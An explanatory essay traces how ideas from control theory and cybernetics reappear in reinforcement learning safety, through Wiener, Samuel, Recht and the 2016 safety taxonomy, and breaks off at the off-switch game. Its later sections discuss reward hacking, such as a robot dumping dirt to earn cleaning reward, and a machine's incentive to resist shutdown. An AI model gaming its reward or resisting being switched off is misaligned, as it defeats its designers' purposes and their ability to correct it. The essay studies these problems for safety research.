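# Control theory and cybernetics ideas rediscovered in reinforcement learning safety

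## What control theory and reinforcement learning safety share, and the charge of rediscovery

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with making a changing system behave as its designer wants, such as holding an aircraft level or keeping a chemical reactor at its working temperature. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is a wider study of feedback in machines, animals and organisations. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Go, make robots walk and train language models on human ratings. Reinforcement learning safety is the study of how to keep such a program from doing harm while it learns and afterwards.

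Several researchers who know both fields complain that much of the work on reinforcement learning safety repeats what control engineers had already worked out. The complaint is partly about credit, but if it is right, people who build learning systems are also having to relearn lessons that aviation and process engineering learned long ago. Whether it is right depends on the result.

### One loop in two vocabularies

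Cruise control in a car is a simple but complete control system. The driver sets a speed of 100 km/h. At regular intervals, a sensor measures the actual speed, a computer compares it with the set speed, and a motor opens or closes the throttle. Control engineers call the car the *plant* and the computer's rule the *controller*. The arrangement is a *closed loop* because the controller's actions change the car's speed, and therefore what the controller observes next. In open-loop control, the designer fixes the throttle settings in advance and nothing measures the result, which works on a flat road but not on a hill.

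A reinforcement learning researcher would describe the same car in other words.

| In the car | Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle and the road | Plant | Environment |
| The rule in the computer | Controller | Policy |
| The throttle setting | Input, or control action | Action |
| Distance from the set speed | Cost, to minimise | Reward (the cost with its sign reversed), to maximise |
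| Expected total from now on | Cost-to-go | Value function |
| Hills and wind | Disturbance | Randomness in the transitions |

Both fields start from the *state*, which is whatever one must know about the plant now to predict its future, given the inputs still to come. The Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2018), in *Total Control*, gives the example of a quadrotor drone that has to climb from one metre above the ground to two. Its state is its position together with its velocity, since a drone at one metre may be hovering or falling. The two fields then write the movement of the state differently, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by researchers from both. The control theorist usually writes

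$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ a fixed rule and $\eta_t$ a disturbance from outside. The reinforcement learning researcher writes

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

so that the next state is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the present state and action. If $\eta_t$ is random, the first form is a case of the second. An engineer may also treat $\eta_t$ as an opponent, however, and design for the worst disturbance it could produce.

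A *model* is the designer's version of $f$ or $p$. In the lecture post *Small World Models* (2026), Recht wants a model to be rich enough to cover whatever the plant might do and small enough for a computer to derive a policy from it. No model is exact, and the difference between the model and the real plant is called *model mismatch*.

Mismatch matters because of *stability*. A target state is stable under a given controller if the loop, once at the target, stays there, and if a loop that starts nearby stays nearby. It is asymptotically stable if the loop also returns to the target. Suppose, with invented numbers and no drag, that $x_t$ is the car's deviation from the set speed in km/h and that the computer acts once a second. The throttle changes the speed by $b$ times the action, and the controller applies $a_t = -kx_t$. Then

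$$x_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,x_t.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the deviation halves every second, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If the same controller is used in a car that responds five times as strongly, so that $b = 2.5$, the factor becomes $-1.5$. A car that was 10 km/h too fast is then 15 km/h too slow a second later and 22.5 km/h too fast a second after that. Inspecting the controller's formula alone would not reveal this danger.

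Reinforcement learning collects these pieces in the *Markov decision process*. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list its six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present state and action. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted total,

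$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

If the reward is a cost $c$ with its sign reversed, $r = -c$, then maximising this total is the same as minimising the expected discounted cost. That is a problem in optimal control, the part of control theory that looks for the cheapest policy. Both fields solve it by dynamic programming, which rests on a recursion for the best achievable value $V^\star$ of each state:

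$$V^\star(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\star(s') \right\}.$$

The value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so neither field can apply this recursion directly to large problems. Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, avoids this by assuming a particular structure for the plant and the controller. Reinforcement learning instead fits a flexible function, today usually a neural network, to data.

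### How reinforcement learning safety named its problems

Much of the safety vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Public debate at the time focused on superintelligence, but they wanted problems that researchers could experiment on with existing methods. They chose accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the problems with real-world cases, puts the literature behind the 2016 taxonomy at 170 papers.

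The running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices. Two of the five problems come from a wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (*negative side effects*), or it disables its own vision to collect its reward for seeing no mess (*reward hacking*). With *scalable oversight*, the right objective exists but is impractical to apply often enough, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy. The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct. In *safe exploration*, the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In *distributional shift*, the robot carries habits from an office to a factory floor, where they may be dangerous, and does not notice the difference.

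A control engineer would recognise some of the remedies. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter with a hard-coded avoidance routine that overrides its learned policy whenever it flies too close to the ground. They also suggest letting a learner act freely inside a region from which recovery is certain, and allowing a dive as long as a trusted policy could still pull out of it. They write that the free region "seems related to H-infinity control", which is the design of controllers that limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. They call one idea in their discussion of side effects "somewhat reminiscent of reachability analysis", which computes the states a controlled system can reach. They mention both methods only in passing and use no theorems from either.

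They also reported a sizable body of earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but rather little on side effects and reward hacking. A charge of rediscovery should therefore apply more strongly to the first two problems. The later use of the word "safe" also suggests this. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of it in the reinforcement learning literature: performing consistently under varied conditions, keeping within constraints, pursuing the task's true objective, and accepting human intervention. Control engineering has long traditions of work on the first two, and the study of human operators has one on the last. The third is harder to place, because a control problem normally starts from an objective that somebody has already written down.

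### The charge, and Recht's quarrel with both fields

Recht (2018) gives the clearest statement of the charge at the start of his survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*. He writes that reinforcement learning studies how to use past data to improve the future handling of a dynamical system, and that a control engineer might object that "this is precisely the scope of control theory". He adds that the two communities "remain practically disjoint" and have developed very different approaches to the same problems. In a set of slides, *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens*, he traced the split to institutions. Control researchers work in engineering departments, study continuous quantities, derive actions from models and publish in IEEE journals, while reinforcement learning researchers work in computer science departments, prefer discrete problems, derive actions from data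 and publish in *Science*.

Others have said similar things. The abstract of *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*, a 2020 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes reinforcement learning as an agent in feedback with its environment and notes that feedback control had delivered superhuman performance in engineering for decades. The suspicion exists inside machine learning too. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models from human feedback, and the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert titled an episode of their podcast *Cybernetics, Feedback, and Reinventionism in CS*.

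Recht backed the charge with a test case, the *linear quadratic regulator*. The plant is linear, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$, and the cost at each step is $s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t$, where the matrix $Q$ weights distance from the target and $R$ weights effort. When $A$ and $B$ are known, textbooks give the best controller, which is linear and, under the usual conditions, makes the loop stable. When they are unknown, Recht showed that a simple scheme, estimating the matrices from data and then applying the textbook solution, did considerably better, in theory and in practice, than the model-free methods then popular in deep reinforcement learning, which learn a policy without estimating the plant. A linear plant favours methods that assume linearity, but Recht reported the same pattern in some harder nonlinear tasks.

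His own writing also limits the charge of rediscovery. In *Total Control* he was surprised at how little anyone, in control theory or reinforcement learning, knew about the number of trials needed to control an unknown plant well. Vernade and colleagues also describe decades of mutual influence between the fields, though they say a gap persists. By their account, reinforcement learning took shape in the 1980s and after, when researchers connected a method for training neural networks to adaptive control and to approximate dynamic programming.

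Vernade and colleagues attribute that gap to where each field does its work. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times harmlessly, and its researchers trust benchmarks. Control researchers, whose field developed around physical plants, want a mathematical certificate before they switch anything on and have historically ranked stability above optimality. Recht draws the contrast more rudely in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a post for his Berkeley seminar on feedback and learning. He writes that people in AI "just do stuff" and patch the bugs as they appear, while control theorists want you to learn advanced operator theory before you think about building anything. AI safety people, he adds, apparently expect to reach safety by spending billions on a superintelligent machine. That last remark describes the 2016 agenda poorly, since its examples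 involve vases and mops, although Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models.

The post is just as critical of control theory. Recht argues that optimal control is presented as a universal recipe for decisions under uncertainty but does not work as one. Exact solutions are out of reach over even a modestly long horizon, so designers approximate, and then they can never be sure they have solved the original problem. When measurements are uncertain, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists expect to rule out any efficient algorithm, and at worst undecidable. Optimal control is still useful for tuning several interacting loops, because the designer can adjust $Q$ and $R$ instead of dozens of separate controller settings. The linear quadratic regulator also seemed for a while to tolerate large errors in the model, but John Doyle's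 famous counterexample showed that this tolerance is not guaranteed once the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements. Robust control, which builds in the tolerance from the start, is difficult, and Recht is not sure that Berkeley ever teaches it. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

This weakens any version of the charge in which control theory had the answers ready, but less than Recht's tone suggests, because his argument is about optimisation. Adaptive control often gives up on optimality and requires only that the plant follow its target and that no signal grow without limit. Vernade and colleagues describe methods that achieve this for broad classes of nonlinear plants. Recht makes the same distinction in *You Play to Win the Game* (2026), where he says that classical control uses feedback to stabilise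 a plant and recover from failure, whereas optimal control and machine learning use it because more information allows better decisions. He then describes reinforcement learning and robust control as the same repeated game, except that the player's opponent is chance in reinforcement learning and an adversary in robust control. Old results about simple plants still deserve attention because, as he writes in *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), nobody should just hope that a weakness found in a linear system is absent from a harder, nonlinear one.

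### Four questions

Rediscovery is hard to test across whole fields but easier to test for a single pair of constructions, one from control theory or cybernetics and one from reinforcement learning safety. Four questions cover most of that test.

Cost and reward are the same formal object up to a minus sign, but other paired concepts in control theory and reinforcement learning only look alike. Adaptive control often relies on a matching assumption, that some setting of the controller would make the plant behave exactly like a chosen reference model. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes realisability, that the best policy is in the class the program searches. Vernade and colleagues say that these two assumptions play similar roles, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same. A fair test of whether two concepts are the same is whether a theorem about one applies to the other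 without a new proof.

Reference lists show fairly clearly whether the first papers cited the older work. But a citation shows only that the researchers were aware of that work, as with H-infinity control in 2016, and researchers may also have picked up an idea from a course or a colleague without citing it.

Rediscovery does practical harm when knowledge from the older field goes unused. In Recht's test case, that knowledge was to estimate the plant (the system being controlled) first, and anyone who skipped this step needed more data and got a worse controller.

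Recht's survey also gives an example of what the newer field added. Researchers who combined learning theory with control could say how well a controller performs after a finite amount of data. The newer field may also have contributed methods that work where no one can write down a model, and names for failures such as reward hacking, which there is little reason to discuss in a theory that takes the objective as given.

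The answers sort the cases into three kinds. *Rediscovery* means that researchers reached the same construction without citing the older one. *Import* means that they knowingly adopted it. *Parallel work* resembles the older work but addresses a different problem. The free region for exploration and H-infinity control are probably parallel work. The control method limits the effect of disturbances on a plant for which the designer has a model, while the exploration proposal concerns where a learner may safely try actions it does not yet understand. The Markov decision process fits none of the three kinds, since both fields inherited it with dynamic programming. A case can also be mixed, as when researchers import a definition with full credit and then rediscover, through failed experiments, the difficulties that the older literature associated with it.

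## How artificial intelligence separated from cybernetics in the 1950s

In 1950, someone who wanted to build a machine that learned from experience would probably have called the work cybernetics. The field grew partly out of gunnery. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an American wartime research committee whose control systems division developed gun directors and radar-controlled devices. The committee also funded Wiener's plans for an anti-aircraft system that would use statistics to predict where an enemy plane was heading. In 1943, Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow argued that feedback can give a machine a purpose, because the machine measures how far it is from a goal and acts to close the gap.

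Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) proposed a single science of communication and control for machines, nervous systems and societies. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the word then caught on among participants in a series of conferences that the Macy Foundation had sponsored since 1946. The American Society for Cybernetics lists Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson in the core group of the first meeting. The historian Ronald Kline regards this breadth as a weakness. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of his 2015 book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes cybernetics as at once a field of study, a worldview, a fad and a theory of automation and control. Only the last of these overlaps much with control theory.

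### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, together with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence". Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* quotes their founding conjecture, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

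McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 for the 1956 workshop and getting $7,500. Participants came for short stays that did not all overlap, and they did no real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers.

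McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name "artificial intelligence". The first came from editing *Automata Studies* with Shannon, who had wanted a modest title for the volume. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, so for the workshop he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He repeated this explanation in 2006 in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, adding that few of the papers had dealt with making machines behave intelligently.

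McCarthy gave the second reason in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field. He wrote that one purpose of the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". The concentration of cybernetics on analog feedback seemed misguided to him, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy wrote all three accounts at least thirty years after the event. He said in 1987 that he was working from memory and that the job needed a historian. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relationships among the three subjects in the 1950s as complex. The organisers' careers fit that description. Minsky had built a small neural network machine in 1950. He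 told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him, but he acknowledged the influence of Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences.

### Symbols and signals

McCarthy's complaint about analog feedback had technical substance. The fullest account by a participant is Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), in which he warns readers that he is a partisan. In his view, the central disagreement was over what kind of system to use to describe intelligence. Cyberneticians, like physicists and engineers, described a system's state with continuous variables and its behaviour with differential equations or networks. AI researchers described the state with symbols in a data structure and the behaviour with a program.

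Cruise control belongs to the first kind because speed is a number that can be slightly too high, and the controller can shrink the error a little at a time. Newell and Simon's logic program belongs to the second because its state was a collection of formulas, and its possible actions were rules for deriving new ones. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, the program treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of these actions. If ten rules apply at every step (an invented figure), an eight-step proof is one of 100 million possible sequences. The program therefore used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising branches.

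Feedback like that in cruise control is little help with this problem, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a half-finished proof is from a finished one. Replacing a single symbol turns "p or not p", which is always true, into "p and not p", which is always false. Stability is just as hard to apply to proofs, because its definition depends on states being near each other. Search has the opposite weakness, since a program that plans a whole sequence of actions and then executes it without checking the results is running in open loop, with no feedback to correct its errors. Newell wrote that theories expressed in different classes of system are "almost totally incomparable", and that researchers' intuitions about which problems matter depend on the class they have adopted.

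The same two groups also disagreed on three other points. Cyberneticians and their allies in pattern recognition studied perception, took the nervous system as their guide and built machines that learned, while AI researchers studied problem solving, drew on psychology and built programs that performed a task well from the start. Samuel's checkers program was an exception, but learning by trial and error, the core of reinforcement learning, was generally closer to the cybernetic side.

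### Departments, conferences and money

Newell recalled that even after the new name appeared, everyone working on mechanical accounts of the mind knew the others' work and went to the same conferences through the early 1960s. By about 1965 they had split between departments, with those who thought in continuous systems in electrical engineering and the AI researchers in the new departments of computer science. The main international AI conference confirmed this existing separation in 1971, when it decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

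A few people built most of the AI side of the split. McCarthy and Minsky started their group in 1958 at MIT, where Wiener was teaching when he published his 1960 warning about machines with badly chosen purposes. McCarthy then founded a second laboratory at Stanford, and Newell and Simon founded a third at what became Carnegie Mellon. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, these four men were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. According to the same column, the field's leaders deliberately excluded topics inherited from cybernetics.

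Funding made it easier for AI to separate from cybernetics. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers. It avoided them thanks to ARPA, a new research agency of the US Defense Department. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the underlying science, and ARPA gave him an office and a budget to support it. The scientific establishment, McCarthy wrote, "was only minimally, if at all, consulted", so researchers who could have pointed out an overlap with control engineering had little say. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, notes that historians usually attribute the collapse of cybernetics to external causes such as lack of funds, although he looks for the cause in its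 own theory of what a machine is.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), who are control engineers, write in *When control meets large language models* that cybernetics and AI had instead become closely intertwined by the 1960s, citing the Stanford Cart as an example. An engineer built the Cart to test whether an operator on Earth could steer a lunar rover, and graduate students later taught it to follow a white line and avoid obstacles using a camera. A moving robot needs feedback whatever its builders call their field, so the Cart shows that techniques crossed the boundary between the fields, but it does not contradict Newell's account of where people worked and which conferences took their papers.

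Nosrati and colleagues also trace the term "reinforcement learning" to 1960s research on adaptive control and pattern recognition, citing Waltz and Fu (1965) and Mendel (1966). If they are right, the field took its name from engineers, and later engineers in the same tradition accused it of ignoring them.

### Bellman's recursion in both fields

The two fields also came to share mathematics, though slowly. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which gives the recursion for the value $V^\star$ of a state. *The communities of sequential decision problems* traces the same recursive equation to Hamilton and Jacobi in the 1800s, and adds that control researchers mostly applied the idea to deterministic problems with continuous states. In the late 1950s Bellman and Rudolf Kalman saw that the equation has an exact solution when the cost is quadratic, as in the linear quadratic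 regulator. Control theorists today also work on approximate solutions for harder problems. In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas treats "neuro-dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning" as names for the same methods.

For years, few people saw the connection. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart. Their paper appeared in the engineering journal *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research in England, read the paper on a flight home in 1987. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that the algorithm seemed "curiously unrelated to other theory". He looked for a theory in the company library, which was "luckily" small and a little out of date, and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

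The book assumed that the designer knew every transition probability. Watkins asked what an animal could do if it lived inside such a problem without knowing them. His answer was to estimate a value for each pair of state and action,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b),$$

which is Bellman's recursion with the first action held fixed. The best policy chooses the action with the largest $Q$. Since the learner does not know $p$, it starts with guesses $\hat Q$ and corrects one of them after every step:

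$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \hat Q(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\left[r_t + \gamma \max_b \hat Q(s_{t+1},b) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The bracket is an error signal, and $\beta_t$ determines how much of the error the learner corrects. Suppose the old guess is 4, the reward is 1, the best guess at the next state is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the error is 6. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the guess rises to 4.6. This method is *Q-learning*, which Watkins set out in his 1989 thesis.

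In their textbook's history chapter, reposted as *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), Sutton and Barto write that nobody made the connection sooner probably mainly because the disciplines were separate and had different goals. They also suspect that people thought dynamic programming needed an accurate model, which would have hidden its relevance to learning. Watkins was not quite alone, since Paul Werbos had a related proposal in the 1989 proceedings of a control conference.

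### What the reinforcement learning side knew

Sutton, Barto and Williams soon took the idea to control engineers, presenting *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* at the 1991 American Control Conference. An IEEE control magazine printed the paper in April 1992. Its title classifies reinforcement learning by two distinctions that engineers already used.

The paper distinguishes tracking, in which the designer supplies a path for the plant to follow, from optimal control, in which the designer supplies only a quantity to maximise or minimise. For a two-legged robot, the paper's example, nobody may be able to specify how the limbs should move, but a designer can require it to go forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. Adaptive control had concentrated on tracking, which was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers. The paper also distinguishes indirect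 methods, which estimate a model of the plant and then derive a controller from it, from direct methods, which find a controller without estimating a model. Most existing adaptive methods for Markov decision processes were indirect. Q-learning was direct and needed far less computation at each step.

The paper's references show that Sutton and colleagues knew the other field. They cite work on the adaptive control of Markov chains from 1974 onwards, a direct method that Wheeler and Narendra published in 1986, and a 1988 paper on dual control, the trade-off between estimating a plant and controlling it. They say that the closest relative of Q-learning was a method that Jalali and Ferguson developed independently. That method required an explicit model. Jalali and Ferguson presented it in 1989, the year of Watkins's thesis, so neither side could have overlooked an older result by the other.

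The 1992 paper also anticipated part of Recht's later criticism. It acknowledged that the choice between direct and indirect methods matters little when deriving a controller from a model takes little computation, as it does for linear plants. Recht's linear test case therefore does not refute the paper's argument for direct methods, which concerned nonlinear optimal control, where that derivation takes a lot of computation.

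Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition, because any algorithm able to solve the problem would have to meet it. But it is a severe condition for safety, because the learner must also try dangerous actions. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), for example, would have to try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Watkins, who introduced Q-learning, now writes that reinforcement learning provides "half an algorithm", and that the other half is the control of exploration.

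In their standard survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore traced the subject to the early days of cybernetics and gave adaptive control a one-paragraph section. They called it "a much more mature discipline" and listed its usual assumptions: smooth dynamics, states and actions that are vectors, and a model whose structure the designer knows even if its parameters are uncertain. They wrote that these assumptions had led to robust algorithms in wide use. The paragraph uses no results from the two textbooks it cites, but later researchers who missed the control literature had a reference to it in a survey of their own field.

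### Whether the problems were simply different

That list of assumptions could suggest that the fields parted for good reasons. Most of the theory that Kaelbling and colleagues surveyed dealt with a finite set of states that a computer can list in memory, and a controller designed for a smooth plant does not obviously apply to such a set. Newell's history supports the same reading for the 1950s. He wrote that researchers in cybernetics did not work on problem solving at all, and that each camp took up the tasks that its own kind of system made easiest.

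A citation study would help to test this. The best-known one, *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), covers 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. When the hundred most cited authors were linked by how often papers cite them together, they formed two clusters, symbolic AI and connectionism (the study of neural networks). This confirms that a split like the one Newell described left a lasting mark on citations within AI. However, none of the study's search terms refers to control theory, cybernetics or reinforcement learning, so it does not measure the distance between reinforcement learning and control.

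Without such a measurement, the argument that the fields separated because they worked on different problems is convincing for the logic programs of 1956 but much weaker for reinforcement learning. A theorem about the stability of a continuous loop would have been of little use to Newell and Simon, whose program searched for proofs. But Watkins needed a result that control theorists had known for a quarter of a century, and he found it because his employer's library had kept an old book. The problem it solved differed from his only in that the designer knew the transition probabilities.

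## Wiener's warnings and the good regulator theorem in alignment theory

Wiener's contribution to AI safety is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a four-page article in *Science* with no equations. In it, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, which many people took to mean that humans could always interfere with a machine. Wiener replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them both effective and dangerous. A machine pursues the purpose its owner stated, which may not be the one the owner intended. It may act too fast for anyone to correct it, and if it learns, it can surprise the people who built it.

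Half a century later, alignment researchers turned parts of this into theorems. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener argued that if two agents foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and one has communicated only part of that purpose to the other, the results will be disappointing. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could likewise win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything its country cares about, including survival. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars instead, because fighting enough of them for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity.

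In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared automation to the magic of folk tales, which is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what you ask for, even if you should have asked for something else. One of his examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation from the factory where a machine has just killed their son.

The modern name for this problem is *reward misspecification*. The designer wants a system to maximise one reward function, $r$, but writes down another, $\hat r$, and the policy that maximises $\hat r$ does badly on $r$. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Suppose that picking up a pile of dirt takes one step and earns 1, and that dumping it out again takes one step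 and earns nothing. On a clean floor, a robot that rests earns 0 for ever. A robot that alternately dumps and cleans earns

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 4.7 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Dumping dirt is therefore the optimal policy, and a better learning algorithm will find it more reliably.

The calculation is short, but it proves a point previously made with a fable, and the failure in it involves no misunderstanding. That answers part of an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* credits Wiener with foreshadowing the alignment problem and then dismisses it as self-refuting. In his view, the disaster stories need people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire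 brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. The vacuum robot makes no such blunder, since it maximises exactly the reward it has. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because anyone who watched the robot for an hour would notice the dumping. Wiener's war machine is harder to test, because only a war would test it adequately.

### Too fast to correct

In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene in time, we had better be quite sure of "the purpose put into the machine". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted the sentence at the start of their paper but replaced the words about speed with an ellipsis, which left mainly a warning about objectives.

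Wiener considered speed at least half of the problem. Human action depends on feedback, he wrote, so the power to stop a machine is useless without the information that tells us when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Our understanding of a machine therefore has to keep pace with its performance, since an explanation is no help once the machine has finished its task.

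Control engineers study the same difficulty as *delay*. Take the earlier cruise controller that halved the car's deviation every second, and suppose that its measurements now arrive three seconds late. The deviation then follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-3}.$$

If the car has been 10 km/h too fast for a few seconds when the controller starts, it is 12.5 km/h too slow five seconds later and 15 km/h too fast seven seconds after that. The swings keep growing, although the controller has the right purpose and corrects as strongly as before. A person supervising a much faster machine is in the same position as this controller. Wiener, writing for general readers, gave no such calculation, but he said that trouble arises whenever two controllers that operate on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

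*God and Golem, Inc.* favours human intervention over fail-safe devices as a remedy. People usually get what they want by checking their progress along the way, so that "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He considered fail-safe design of very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised. For example, an engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it fails, but only if he has thought of the explosion.

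### Samuel's refutation

Wiener's main evidence that learning machines surprise their makers was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, with no weights specified. Wiener described how such a program adjusts the weights by comparing the games it has won and lost. He concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The designer also loses sight of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and so may not foresee a harmful result in time to prevent it.

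Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September, the core of which is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

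This is a fair reply to one theme in Wiener's article, the old fear that machines will come to dominate their makers. It does not answer his argument about purposes, because a machine that contains only what the programmer put in also contains any mistake in the stated purpose. It also does not answer his point about speed. Four years later, Samuel came very close to Wiener's premise when he explained his defeats at checkers in an interview for *Fortune* magazine. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he insisted that the machine used no knowledge beyond human reach. Its memory, accuracy and speed simply let it complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

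Samuel and Wiener disagreed about surprise partly because Samuel was talking about the rules for learning, which he had put in, while Wiener was talking about what the machine learned by them. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener granted that the designer had built in the machine's intelligence "in one sense", but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and had won again after some further instruction, though by the time of Burck's article the machine was consistently ahead.

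Samuel allowed one exception in 1964. Someone might build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Researchers have since built neural networks that outperform people at many tasks without copying the brain in detail, so the exception covers far more than he expected. He did not change his mind about Wiener. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), his comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, describes an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and calls the fears largely unjustified, yet it also criticises Wiener for having underestimated computers in 1952.

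Samuel concedes more than he seems to have noticed when he writes of "subsidiary intentions". A machine with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gives it a will to live, because it cannot finish the task if it is switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues turned this worry into a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). They begin with Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and then ask when a robot would let us switch it off.

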